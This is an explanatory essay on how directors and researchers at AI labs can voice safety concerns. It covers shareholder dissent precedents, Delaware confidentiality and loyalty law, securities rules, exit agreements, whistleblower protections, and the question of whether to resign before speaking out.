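Wilson and Schnatter had the largest stakes, at 27% and 30%, which made them too powerful to ignore and helped each of them negotiate a settlement. But neither won a majority, and in 2014 Wilson had almost no support beyond his own shares. Disney and Gold owned far less but got further, because they persuaded other shareholders to vote with them.

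They did that partly by choosing complaints that investors could check for themselves, such as ABC's ratings and Pixar's departure. They also resigned three months before the vote, whereas Wilson gave other shareholders a few hours. And they asked for very little, since a pension fund could withhold its vote from Eisner without supporting a rival or taking responsibility for what came next.

Perot's facts were also sound, but he gained allies only after he had sold his shares and given up his seat. If the pension funds had spoken up in the summer of 1986, GM's board might have found it harder to pay him to leave.

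Critics found allies more easily when the company was performing poorly. Disney's critics won 45% of the vote in a bad year and almost none the next, when the business had improved. Lululemon's falling share price probably helped Wilson as much as his arguments did in 2026.

These cases don't show how likely an ordinary director is to succeed. The men involved were rich, most had founded the company or belonged to the founder's family, and newspapers followed their quarrels closely. It would be much harder to find cases where a director with no stake and no famous name complained and was quietly replaced. Studies of many companies are a better guide to how often criticism succeeds.

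### What carries over to AI labs

A safety critic on a lab's board usually has neither shares, as Wilson did, nor shareholders to appeal to, as Roy Disney did. Christiano owns no OpenAI stock, and the OpenAI Foundation, whose board he sits on, has no shareholders, so he could not take a complaint to an annual meeting. He would need to persuade five of the other ten directors to form a majority. Outside the boardroom, his most useful allies would probably be OpenAI's researchers and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who can hold the Foundation to its charitable mission.

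The events of 2023 at OpenAI fit the older pattern quite well. Toner and her colleagues had the votes to dismiss Altman but too few allies to keep him out. OpenAI's employees had the kind of power that pension funds had at Disney, because they could leave for Microsoft.

Anthropic's public shareholders could do less than Disney's, because the co-founders hold just over half of the general vote. If the public withheld 45% of its votes from a director, as Disney's shareholders did from Eisner, that would be only about 22% of the total. It might still embarrass the company, which was all the Disney vote could do by itself, since Eisner kept his seat. But four of Anthropic's seven directors answer to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so a critic on that board would do better to convince the trustees. Of the large AI developers, Microsoft is the most exposed to a campaign like the one at Disney, because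 it has no controlling founder.

Directors who complain about safety also have a harder time persuading investors. Perot, Disney and Wilson all argued that management was costing shareholders money. A director who wants a lab to slow down asks shareholders to accept lower profits, at least for a while, to reduce a risk that falls mostly on other people. Incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face give that director evidence that can be checked, much as Pixar's departure did for Gold and Disney, but a lab's share price could still rise after such an incident.

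Owning no stock helps a critic in one way, because the company has no shares to buy in exchange for silence. GM could include Perot's promise of silence in a deal to buy his shares for hundreds of millions of dollars, and Lululemon could offer board seats in return for Wilson's. A lab can't offer a similar deal to a director who holds no shares and wants safer models, except by making the models safer. Former employees are more vulnerable. OpenAI's old exit agreements reportedly put their shares at risk, which would have been a far stronger reason to keep quiet than the $7.5 million penalty was for Perot.

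## What may a sitting director legally say in public?

Under Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, a sitting director may generally give her opinion of the company if it rests on public facts, but she may not normally reveal what she learned in the boardroom. If she thinks the company is breaking the law, she can usually tell the authorities, but telling a newspaper is risky when the accusation depends on confidential documents. She owes the company more than a director who has left. General Motors needed a contract to stop Ross Perot from criticising it after he left, because the law alone would not have stopped him.

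### Opinions, secrets and accusations

The limits come mainly from the duty of loyalty. A director must "refrain from any conduct that would harm the corporation", according to a precedent quoted in *Shocking Technologies, Inc. v. Michael* (Noble, 2012), the leading case on dissident directors. Delaware judges do not apply this literally, since that would rule out nearly all public criticism. Sam Altman came close to taking the literal view when he complained about Helen Toner's paper. In *Shocking Technologies*, Vice Chancellor John Noble wrote that a board majority may not muzzle a colleague because it dislikes what she says, and that criticising the majority is not necessarily criticising the company.

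A director's duty of confidentiality also does not require them to agree with the board. Scovell (2006), in *Disclosure of Confidential Information by Directors*, a paper on nonprofit boards, treats criticism based on public information as opinion, which the duty does not cover. She warns that such opinion can be hard to tell apart from disclosure of confidential information. For example, a director who says "our security is poor" may be relying on news reports or on board papers.

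An organisation can restrict its directors' speech more than the law does. Disney's 2003 policy barred directors from talking to the media. In 2006 a committee of the American Civil Liberties Union proposed that its directors "may not criticize the ACLU board or staff", but withdrew the proposal after an outcry. Scovell also cites a federal appeals court decision that let a public college's board censure a trustee for advertising against a tax the college wanted. The constitutional right to free speech protects directors even less at a private company, because it restrains only the government.

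Scovell defines confidential information as any non-public information that a director receives in that role, including what colleagues said at a meeting. In *Director Confidentiality*, Moscow found limited legal authority for a blanket rule against disclosing it, and noted that many disclosures do not harm the company or are made with its consent.

Delaware's courts have enforced confidentiality against directors who passed information to allies. In 2023 funds controlled by the investor Carl Icahn, which owned about 1.4% of the genetics company Illumina, got one of their nominees, Andrew Teno, elected to its board. He gave them privileged documents, which they used to sue other directors. In *Icahn Partners LP et al. v. Francis deSouza et al* (Fioravanti, 2024), the judge ruled that Teno had no right to share the documents and struck the material from the lawsuit. Teno had agreed to a code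 of conduct that forbade such sharing, which counted against him. *The Limits on Sharing Confidential Information with Activists* (Weinstein, Richter and de Wied, 2024) reports that Delaware's Supreme Court declined to hear an early appeal.

Under the Illumina ruling, a director may share confidential information with a shareholder only if the shareholder has the power to put her on the board, through a contract or its votes, or if she controls the shareholder or owes it a fiduciary duty. By that logic, a director elected by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could probably take confidential safety concerns to the trustees, and a director of OpenAI Group PBC could take them to the OpenAI Foundation. Neither body could then pass them to the press. Nor could either director share confidential information with an ordinary shareholder who agreed with her.

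Directors have more latitude to allege wrongdoing, though Delaware has no clear rule for such allegations. Fioravanti said he was not ruling that a director may never breach legal privilege, and gave the example of one who discovers a possible crime and feels compelled to call law enforcement. That example offers very little reassurance to a director who goes to a journalist rather than a prosecutor. In an earlier case, Delaware's courts made shareholders return documents that an anonymous Walmart whistleblower had sent to their lawyers, even though the whistleblower may have acted in good faith.

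A director who publicly accuses someone of misconduct can also face a defamation suit. Truth is a defence, and a public figure such as Altman would have to prove that the director knew the accusation was false or recklessly ignored the truth. When Toner said Altman had lied to other directors, she took a legal risk that her CSET paper had not involved.

Keeping quiet has risks too. In 2019, Delaware's Supreme Court let shareholders of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, sue its directors for failing to set up any board-level system to monitor food safety, after contaminated products had killed three people. Directors of an AI lab who ignored warnings about dangerous models could face a similar claim. But this duty requires them to ask questions and act through the board, and it doesn't give them a right to publish what they learn.

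### Shocking Technologies v. Michael

Shocking Technologies was a start-up in San Jose, California, that developed materials to protect electronics from static. It had almost no revenue and depended on its investors. One of them, Simon Michael, joined its board in 2009 and fell out with the chief executive, Lex Kosowsky, two years later. Michael thought Kosowsky was asking for too many share options and had too much control of the board. He also wanted a second board seat for his group of investors, who had supplied about 60% of the capital but could appoint only one of the six directors.

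By the autumn of 2011 the company was running out of money. Its best hope was Littelfuse, an electronics firm with the right to buy another $3 million of shares until 5 December. Michael called a shareholders' meeting and attacked the management. He also privately told Paul Dickinson of Littelfuse that no other investor was available, and urged him to use this "leverage" to get better terms or a board seat. Michael hoped that a shortage of cash would force Kosowsky to give in.

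Littelfuse bought the shares anyway. Shocking Technologies sued Michael, and after a trial Noble ruled that he had been disloyal both by trying to cut off money the company needed to survive and by giving a secret to someone negotiating against it. Michael argued that better governance would be worth some short-term harm. Noble accepted that a loyal director can sometimes make that trade, but not by putting the company's existence at risk, and he doubted that even purely unselfish motives would have excused it.

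The decision is much more favorable to open criticism than its result suggests. Littelfuse had been considering a further investment of perhaps $10 million to $15 million, but Dickinson dropped the idea after hearing Michael attack the management at the shareholders' meeting. Michael's lawful criticism may therefore have cost the company several times the amount that his unlawful conduct could have cost it but did not. Noble still treated the criticism as legitimate debate and did not count it as part of the breach.

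The judge awarded the company no damages because it could not show that the private conversations had changed what Littelfuse did. He also refused to make Michael pay the company's legal fees, partly because a board majority could use the threat of such bills "to intimidate the inconvenient and annoying director into silence".

The case is a limited guide for AI labs. Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Explains A Director's Duty Of Loyalty* points out that the leaked information was not about wrongdoing, so the decision does not settle how a court would treat a leak that was. Noble also spoke of a dissenter's freedom to share concerns with "other shareholders", a smaller audience than a podcast's. On 29 May 2015 the same court vacated the decision under a rule that allows relief from a final judgment. An update to Delaware Litigation (2012) calls this step unusual but does not say why the court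 took it. Lawyers can still cite Noble's reasoning as a thoughtful view, but no court has to follow it.

Toner's paper would almost certainly pass Noble's test, since it used public facts and was not an attempt to cut off OpenAI's funding. Most of what Paul Christiano has said would pass too. His remark about how much intruders could have taken from OpenAI is harder to judge without knowing whether he relied on press reports or on the safety committee's papers.

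### When the organisation has a mission

At a nonprofit, a director can more easily argue that speaking out serves the organisation. The OpenAI Foundation's directors owe their loyalty to its mission of ensuring that AI benefits humanity, and a warning that drives customers away from OpenAI might well advance that mission. Some lawyers describe a separate "duty of obedience" to a nonprofit's charitable purpose. Scovell thinks a dissenting director could use this duty to justify a disclosure if the board's decision threatened that purpose, but she found no cases that tested the idea.

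The argument's weakness is that the board as a whole decides how to pursue the mission. Scovell notes that a director who discloses something on her own is not acting for the organisation, even if she is sincere. A charity can also suffer when its directors quarrel in public, because donors lose confidence, and executives may start to withhold bad news from a board that leaks.

The draft that Scovell discusses, from the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that writes influential summaries of the law, proposed a compromise under which a nonprofit's director could in good faith give confidential information to the attorney general, another regulator or a court. She would have to reasonably think that this would prevent or remedy harm to the charity. The drafters could not settle on a rule for disclosures to the media and advised directors to consult an independent lawyer first.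 Scovell thought even this compromise was too permissive.

It is sensible to let directors take evidence to regulators but no further, because a nonprofit has no shareholders who could sue. If a Foundation director took evidence to the attorney general of California or Delaware, it would reach an official whose job is to act on it.

Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance a public purpose against the stockholders' financial interests. An Anthropic director accused of disloyalty for saying publicly that the company was releasing models too quickly could cite that purpose in defense. A director of OpenAI Group PBC would have a stronger defense on safety and security, where the charter requires directors to consider only the mission. But the balancing rule applies to board decisions, and it is unclear how far it protects one member's public statements. The rule also does not exempt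 directors from their duty to keep company information confidential.

Christiano and Zico Kolter are directors of the Foundation but only observers at the for-profit company. Observers generally owe a company no fiduciary duty, so companies usually bind them to secrecy by contract. Their observer status probably makes little difference to what either man can reveal, since their duty to the Foundation also covers what they learn on its behalf.

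### What changes when a lab sells shares to the public

Anthropic's directors have had to follow Regulation FD ("fair disclosure") since the company's shares began trading in November 2026. This Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule stops listed companies from giving important news to favoured investors first. Its definition of a "senior official", whose words can bind the company, includes any director.

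Suppose an Anthropic director told a fund manager over dinner that the next Claude model would be six months late because of a safety problem. If she spoke for the company and knew the news was important and not yet public, Anthropic would have to announce it at the same moment. If she let it slip, Anthropic would have to publish it promptly once a senior official realised what had happened, normally within 24 hours or before the next day's trading.

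Under Regulation FD, a director who reveals information in breach of her duty to the company is not speaking on its behalf, so the company has not broken the rule. She could be charged with helping someone else trade on inside information, though prosecutors would normally have to show that she expected some personal benefit. A director who leaks purely out of concern for safety might avoid that charge but still have breached her duty of loyalty.

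The rule barely restricts ordinary criticism. It covers nonpublic facts that a reasonable investor would consider important, and it applies to disclosures to investors and market professionals, not to journalists. An Anthropic director could say on television that the industry is moving too fast. But listed companies tend to be more cautious than the rule requires, and often let only a few named executives speak to investors.

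Share offerings bring tighter limits. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company may not offer shares to the public before it files a registration statement with the SEC. Until the SEC declares the statement effective, written offers must take the form of an approved prospectus. The law defines "offer" broadly enough to include an interview that stirs up interest in the shares. Google's founders gave one to Playboy in 2004, and when it appeared during the company's offering, Google reprinted it in full in its prospectus. Dealers must also keep supplying a prospectus for 25 days after a listing like Anthropic's, so companies usually stay quiet until that period ends, which for Anthropic is in mid-December 2026.

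These restrictions are aimed at praise, and a director's warning that her lab's products might kill people would be unlikely to increase demand for its shares. Her bigger risk is contradicting the prospectus. Every director is personally liable for serious misstatements in a registration statement unless she can show that she investigated and reasonably believed the statement was true. A director who thinks the safety section is false can protect herself by resigning before the registration statement takes effect and telling both the SEC and the company in writing that she takes no responsibility for that section.

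OpenAI is still private, so Regulation FD does not apply to it, and Christiano can discuss the company without triggering a duty to publish anything. The ban on securities fraud does cover sales of private shares, including employees' sales to investors. If OpenAI begins seriously preparing its own offering, its lawyers will want to approve interviews by its directors. They would have some difficulty reconciling Christiano's November remarks about weak security with what the prospectus said on the subject.

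### OpenAI's exit agreements

A contract can prohibit speech that the law otherwise allows. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, and some signed terms that also required them to keep the agreement secret. The news site Vox exposed the practice that month and published some of the documents.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign. In a statement reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, he said it was clear from the paperwork and his exchanges with the company that he would lose his vested equity (pay he had already earned) within 60 days if he refused. He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak mattered more, and he told OpenAI that he thought the policy was unethical.

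Altman said he had not known about the threat to employees' equity. Kokotajlo found it concerning that leaders who had approved the policy claimed not to know of it. After the policy became public, OpenAI told former employees that it was removing the clauses from its standard departure papers and releasing people from existing ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". In a mutual agreement, the company also promises not to criticise the employee. That exception probably covers few people, but they are likely to be senior people who could negotiate, the group most likely to join a lab's board. Christiano signed the standard agreement when he left in 2021.

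In an open letter that June, "A Right to Warn", thirteen current and former employees of AI labs asked the labs to give up non-disparagement agreements on matters of risk, provide an anonymous way to report concerns, and tolerate open criticism. They also asked labs not to punish staff who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous.

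Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, thought this last request "obviously crazy" because it would let safety staff reveal secrets whenever they judged it right. He said employees had long been free to worry about AI in public, and the only red line was sharing confidential information. His rule for employees is close to Noble's for directors. The letter's signatories had the fair reply that outsiders often cannot judge a warning without some of the confidential facts behind it.

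In its reforms, OpenAI kept ordinary confidentiality agreements, as almost any company would. SEC rules forbid anyone, including a private company, to use such agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. Since January 2026, California has also banned some agreements that would stop safety staff from reporting catastrophic dangers.

### Who has legal protection for reporting danger?

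California's ban is part of SB 53, the state's law on the most advanced AI models. A proposed federal law, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect more people. The European Union's Whistleblower Directive is the only one of the three that expressly includes directors.

| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | EU Whistleblower Directive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Introduced in Congress in May 2025 | Adopted in 2019; applied through national laws |
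| Who is protected | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors | Workers, contractors, shareholders, board members and others |
| Outside directors? | No | Probably not | Yes: Article 4 names "non-executive members" |
| Subject of the report | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of federal law, a serious danger from AI, or weak security | Breaches of EU law in listed fields |
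| Who may receive it | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or certain people inside the company | Federal authorities, Congress, or certain people inside the company | The company or public authorities; the public in some cases |

SB 53 protects an employee who speaks up only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the lab's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk, or that the lab has broken the law. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The law mentions directors mainly as recipients of warnings. Large developers must let safety staff report anonymously and must share the reports at least quarterly with their officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing.

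The federal bill would also protect people who report security flaws that could let someone steal advanced AI, which is close to Christiano's main complaint in November. But because he is an outside director, it would protect him only if a court decided that he counted as a contractor.

Only the EU directive protects some statements to the public. A person may go public if she has reported a breach to the authorities and they have not acted in time, usually within three months. She may also go public at once if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. If the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach, she is not liable for breaking a duty of confidentiality. The EU's AI Act extends the directive to breaches of its rules, including those for the most capable models.

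The EU directive would suit a director worried about losing control of AI better than any American law, but it is doubtful that she could use it. It covers reports of breaches of EU law, so an opinion that the whole industry is reckless is not enough. It is also unclear how far a director living in California could rely on a European country's law if the board of an American parent company removed her.

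An outside director is less exposed than these gaps suggest, because managers cannot dismiss her and she seldom depends on her seat for a living. But if the people who control the seat decide to replace her, she has less statutory protection than a junior safety researcher.

### The dismissals of autumn 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, around the end of September 2026. The company said that an investigation had found they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out". *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI would have good reason to guard that information, because intruders had recently entered its systems.

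The researchers give a different account. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, when OpenAI brought it in to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. He said the company told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. Balesni had been working with other labs on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. In an open letter, the three wrote that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI has not said publicly what any of them shared, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was dangerous or merely unauthorised.

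The researchers' legal position looks weak even on their own account. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research group on AI law, wrote in a post Nolan quoted that California generally protects disclosures to the government or inside the company. It does not protect disclosures to private groups or the press, and he thought it probably shouldn't. METR is a private group, not a regulator, even though OpenAI had invited it in. The researchers would have had a better claim if they had sent evidence of a catastrophic danger to California's attorney general, who subpoenaed OpenAI that same week over its models' security risks. They might also have a better claim if they could prove that OpenAI really fired them for raising concerns internally.

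Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal from OpenAI in 2024 raised similar questions. Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the company's safety team, said that he gave the board a memo about poor security after a serious incident, and that the company officially warned him for it. OpenAI later fired him, officially for leaking information in a document he had sent to outside researchers. According to his account, as thezvi summarises it, the company told him that without the security memo it would only have warned him again. OpenAI has said that his concerns did not lead to his dismissal. If Aschenbrenner is right, the company punished an employee for informing the directors who were supposed to oversee it, which would be more troubling than a dispute over an outside group.

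Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reported that the three fired researchers addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, among other bodies. Kolter and Christiano sit on that committee and are well placed to ask for the results of the investigation. If either decided that OpenAI had treated the researchers unfairly, he could say so in public as his opinion, but he could not normally publish the file that would prove it.

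## Should a director resign before speaking out?

By custom, a director who wants to warn the public about her organisation should resign first. The law does not require this, and she may use public facts to criticise the organisation while still on the board. The custom suits most boards, but it is harder to defend when her vote could affect a dangerous decision.

### The customary view

BoardSource, an American organisation that advises nonprofit boards, says in *A Nonprofit Board’s Dynamics and Processes* that a director who strongly disagrees with a decision should have her vote recorded "in the meeting minutes — not the newspaper". After that, "the board speaks with one voice", and she should join the others in presenting a united front.

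In November 2023, during an online forum argument over Sam Altman's complaint about Helen Toner's paper, one participant wrote that if Toner believed something was so wrong that the public had to know, she should have resigned from OpenAI's board and then made her case. The participant could not imagine any board, for-profit or nonprofit, tolerating public criticism from one of its members. In the participant's view, Toner was one of the few people with a say in important decisions about AI safety, since she could question the executives, argue with the other directors and vote. The participant thought that giving up the right to criticise OpenAI anywhere else was a very good trade for that position.

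The best argument for resigning first is that directors need to hear bad news early. Suppose a lab's chief scientist has a worrying test result and cannot yet explain it. If a director regularly gives interviews about the lab's safety, the scientist has a reason to wait for a reassuring explanation before telling the board. Even if the director has never revealed a secret, the scientist can't be sure that she won't. Directors also need to be able to try out an opinion in a meeting and then abandon it.

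Public dissent can also undermine majority rule. If the losing side of a vote keeps arguing in the press, the outcome starts to depend on who has the largest audience. ASAE's *Transparency and Trust in an Age of Governance Tension*, written for people who run membership associations, warns that a director who openly protests a decision can disproportionately influence members. On a lab's board, a well-known AI researcher would get far more attention than a banker, even when the banker was right.

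Finally, resigning makes a warning easier to believe. A director who stays shares responsibility for the decisions she attacks, and listeners may wonder why she hasn't changed them. If she resigns, she gives up her power in order to criticize, which is evidence that she means it. British cabinet ministers follow a similar rule. Robin Cook, for example, resigned from the government in March 2003 before he spoke against the Iraq war in Parliament.

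### The case for staying

A director who resigns leaves the board to the people they disagree with. If Toner had resigned before publishing her paper, she would have given OpenAI's executives a majority. If Paul Christiano left now, the people who stayed would presumably choose his successor and might prefer somebody less worried.

Several participants in the 2023 discussion thought resigning was especially harmful at a nonprofit, because if directors resign whenever they think the organisation is abandoning its mission, it will abandon the mission faster. One of them compared a dissenting director to a soldier ordered to commit a war crime, who is supposed to disobey rather than leave the crime to someone else. But a soldier who disobeys is refusing to take part. The closer equivalent for a director is voting against the decision, because giving a critical interview does not in itself stop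 anything.

The same participant pointed out that legislators regularly attack the majority in their own chamber, and nobody expects them to resign after losing a vote. This comparison is better, though legislators have voters who need to know what they think, while the OpenAI Foundation's directors have no voters. A board is somewhere between a cabinet and a legislature. It has to make decisions that an organisation can carry out, as a cabinet does, but its outside directors are also supposed to check the executives, as legislators do. When the organisation's mission is to benefit humanity, the public has some interest in knowing whether the directors are doing this.

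Another argument was that if Toner, as a researcher, could publish praise of OpenAI but not criticism, readers would have no reason to trust the praise. A consistent rule would therefore stop her from writing about OpenAI at all. The defender of the custom accepted that something like this followed and asked whether it would be bad. For an AI lab it probably would be, because many of the people qualified to judge its safety work publish research on AI, and some would refuse a board seat if they could no longer write about the lab.

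The custom also depends on the assumption that private complaints have a fair chance of working. Toner later said that directors could not rely on what Altman told them. If that is true, her access was much less useful than it looked. Even the custom's defender described it as a view absorbed from others that might not hold up under careful thought, and agreed that an existential threat could justify breaking it. This is a large concession because Christiano says he is worried about exactly that kind of threat.

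Many dissenting directors leave without making their case publicly. Most nonprofit directors are volunteers, and many resign when holding a minority view becomes uncomfortable, according to an article from Santa Clara University. The organisation then loses a critic it needed, and the public does not learn about the disagreement.

### Hirschman on exit and voice

The standard account of this choice is the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People unhappy with an organisation can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Loyalty makes them more likely to try voice first. Complaints carry more weight when the organisation fears that the complainer will leave, but someone who has already left can't make that threat. The people who care most about quality are often the first to go, so easy exit can leave an organisation with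 fewer and weaker critics.

Some organisations welcome it when critics resign. Washington Monthly quotes Hirschman's observation that those in charge of a "lazy monopoly" may want to give people "whose voice might be uncomfortable" some opportunity to leave. Brito Vieira, who has written on silence in Hirschman's theory, describes the departure of prominent dissenters as a safety valve, because it relieves pressure on the leadership and leaves the remaining critics without a leader.

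A director who stays also risks becoming an accepted dissenter whom colleagues hear out and ignore. Hirschman saw this happen to officials in Lyndon Johnson's administration who doubted the Vietnam war. Their colleagues could feel that they had heard the other side, and soon knew the objections well enough to discount them in advance. The same could happen to Christiano at OpenAI, which appointed him partly for his willingness to challenge assumptions. The company could cite his presence as proof that it listens, even if it never did what he asked.

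Hirschman later revised parts of his theory. He recalled that he had generally treated exit as free and voice as costly, until the American protests of 1970 over Cambodia and the Kent State shootings reminded him that people can find protest rewarding in itself. He also concluded from the collapse of East Germany in 1989 that exit and voice can strengthen each other, because the flight of so many citizens discredited the regime and encouraged those who stayed to demonstrate. So a resignation can embolden the people left behind as well as weaken them.

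### The Axon resignations

Axon makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras. Its AI Ethics Board was a panel of 12 outside advisers rather than company directors, including academics, lawyers, activists and former police officers. For about four years, the panel had some success influencing the company from within. According to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), Axon kept facial recognition out of its products and withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media.

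The company then asked the panel about a drone armed with a Taser, which police might use where they would otherwise fire a gun. The advisers studied the idea for more than a year and saw how it could save lives, but some doubted that all of the country's 18,000 police agencies could be trusted with it, and they also feared that officers would use force more often if they could do so from a distance. In the spring of 2022 they voted 8–4 against even a limited trial.

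A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, decided to announce a much larger plan to station Taser drones in schools and other public places, guided by surveillance cameras. The panel had never considered this use. Its chair, the law professor Barry Friedman, told The Markup (*Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023) that he had "begged" Smith to consult the advisers first, as the panel's operating principles required. Smith announced the plan anyway on 2 June.

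The advisers first publicly called the plan dangerous while still in their posts, but Smith told a reporter that he was pressing ahead. On 6 June nine of the twelve resigned, saying that they had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner". Smith announced the same day that Axon was pausing the project, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). The timing strongly suggests that the resignations helped bring about the pause after the advisers' earlier criticism had failed to, although Axon was also facing wider public criticism.

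The nine did not all object to armed drones. Mecole Jordan-McBride, a community organiser from Chicago, had voted for the limited trial but still resigned. She told The Record that the school plan seemed like an emotional response that nobody had thought through (*Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid's school*). The broken promise of consultation united advisers who disagreed about the technology, and outsiders could easily understand the complaint.

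Axon remained interested in Taser drones after the pause. In September 2022 the company set up a new advisory council, led by one of its own executive vice presidents. A year later The Markup could find no public reports from the council, and the old panel's reports had disappeared from Axon's website. By then Axon had also bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker. A spokesman said the company was still exploring Taser drones but had none for sale.

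Axon's drone business has grown since. *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police* (Roebuck, 2026) reported a $1.2 billion deal covering the United States and Canada, but this doesn't show that Axon has revived the Taser plan. Another company has taken up the general idea. In July 2026, CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters* reported that schools in three states would have drones meant to find and deter a gunman within seconds. The advisers had delayed Axon's project, but they had given up their early view of its plans and never had any influence over its competitors.

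### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on X on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed any other winner would be less careful (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

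Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. Anthropic had already filed confidentially for a share offering, so the shares would probably have been valuable. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which he also criticised. Giving up the Anthropic shares is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but it doesn't show that he was right. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners, but an outsider could have made much the same argument.

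As an insider, Coxon could add testimony about his colleagues, who he said sincerely believed that AI could kill everyone. Two of them confirmed this without resigning. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, put the risk at more than 10% within the next decade and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. This was a small case of exit encouraging voice, as in East Germany. Since both men spoke without resigning, Coxon's most useful claim did not depend on his leaving, though they might not have spoken that week if he had stayed.

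Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini (2026), who complained that he had not explained what anyone should do about the danger. He did urge other researchers to "call for different conditions", but that is not a demand a company can accept or refuse. Neither lab appears to have changed its plans because of him. Axon's chief executive could quickly suspend the single project that its advisers had opposed, but no company could by itself end the race that Coxon opposed.

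Researchers who stay may have more leverage than Coxon had after leaving. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) describes staff at both labs who publicly criticise their employers and push executives towards stronger safety measures. Labs have offered the most sought-after researchers pay worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so executives have reason to fear losing them. In Hirschman's terms, the threat of exit strengthens their voice. Ordinary safety researchers are easier to replace and so seem less protected, as OpenAI's dismissal of three of them that autumn suggests.

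### What a director gives up

Coxon and Axon's advisers had no board vote to give up, so leaving was easier for them than it would be for a director. The advisers knew that Axon could ignore them, and once it stopped consulting them, they had little influence left to lose. Coxon was one researcher at a company with thousands of employees, so although he lost money by resigning, he lost hardly any power over what Anthropic did.

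Christiano owns no OpenAI shares, so resigning would cost him little money, but he would lose his vote on the Foundation's board and his place on the committee that can stop a release. His vote decides a question only when the other ten directors are evenly split. He would also lose the ability to question executives, ask for more tests and persuade his colleagues, which is probably worth more than his vote.

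Directors who resign can say less than one might expect, because they generally still have to keep the board's secrets. They mainly gain freedom from the custom against criticizing their own lab in public, along with the attention that a resignation brings, which they can use only once.

A director with real influence should usually stay, and speak publicly if private efforts fail. Resigning makes more sense when her colleagues have shut her out or expect her to publicly defend something she thinks is dangerous. Resignation is also more effective when the director has an audience that can act, as Roy Disney did with the Walt Disney Company's shareholders.

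### Between silence and resignation

The mildest step is to put the disagreement on the board's record. Jan Masaoka's *What to Do When You Really, Really Disagree with a Board Decision*, published by Blue Avocado, recommends reading out a letter before the vote and asking for it to be included in the minutes. Where people could get hurt, as on a damaged playground, the director should also ask for an independent expert's assessment. If the board refuses, she should make sure the minutes show by name that she voted no.

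A director can easily have a dissent recorded in the minutes, and the record can protect the director if someone later sues. But the public normally doesn't see the minutes, and a court may read them only after the harm has happened. A majority can also try to keep the dissent out of the minutes. One board president wrote to Blue Avocado that colleagues had decided to omit the president's written objections days after a meeting.

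Masaoka opposes campaigning against a decision once the board has made it, but she is less strict than BoardSource about admitting to a disagreement. She suggested to a reader that an outvoted director might tell outsiders that she had disagreed but understood why others voted as they did. If a director of an AI lab said this, the public would at least learn that the board was divided, but it would be an odd statement from a director who thought the decision might kill people.

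A director can also criticise the industry instead of the company, as Christiano mostly does. He can then warn the public without giving a competitor an advantage, and he reveals less about what happens inside OpenAI. But listeners have to guess how much of the criticism applies to his own lab. The method also fails when one lab is clearly worse than the others. A director who knew that about her own company would mislead people by blaming every lab equally.

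Before joining, a director can also agree with the lab on what she may say publicly. One participant in the 2023 discussion, who was about to join a nonprofit's board, had checked that it would accept continued public criticism. A candidate has the most bargaining power at this stage because the organisation wants her and she can still decline. But a lab that dislikes criticism can choose someone else, and a promise of tolerance gives her little protection if the people who control the seat can still replace her. Such terms would be more useful if the lab published them. Outsiders can infer almost nothing from a director's silence unless they know she is free to criticise, in which case it is some evidence that she is satisfied.

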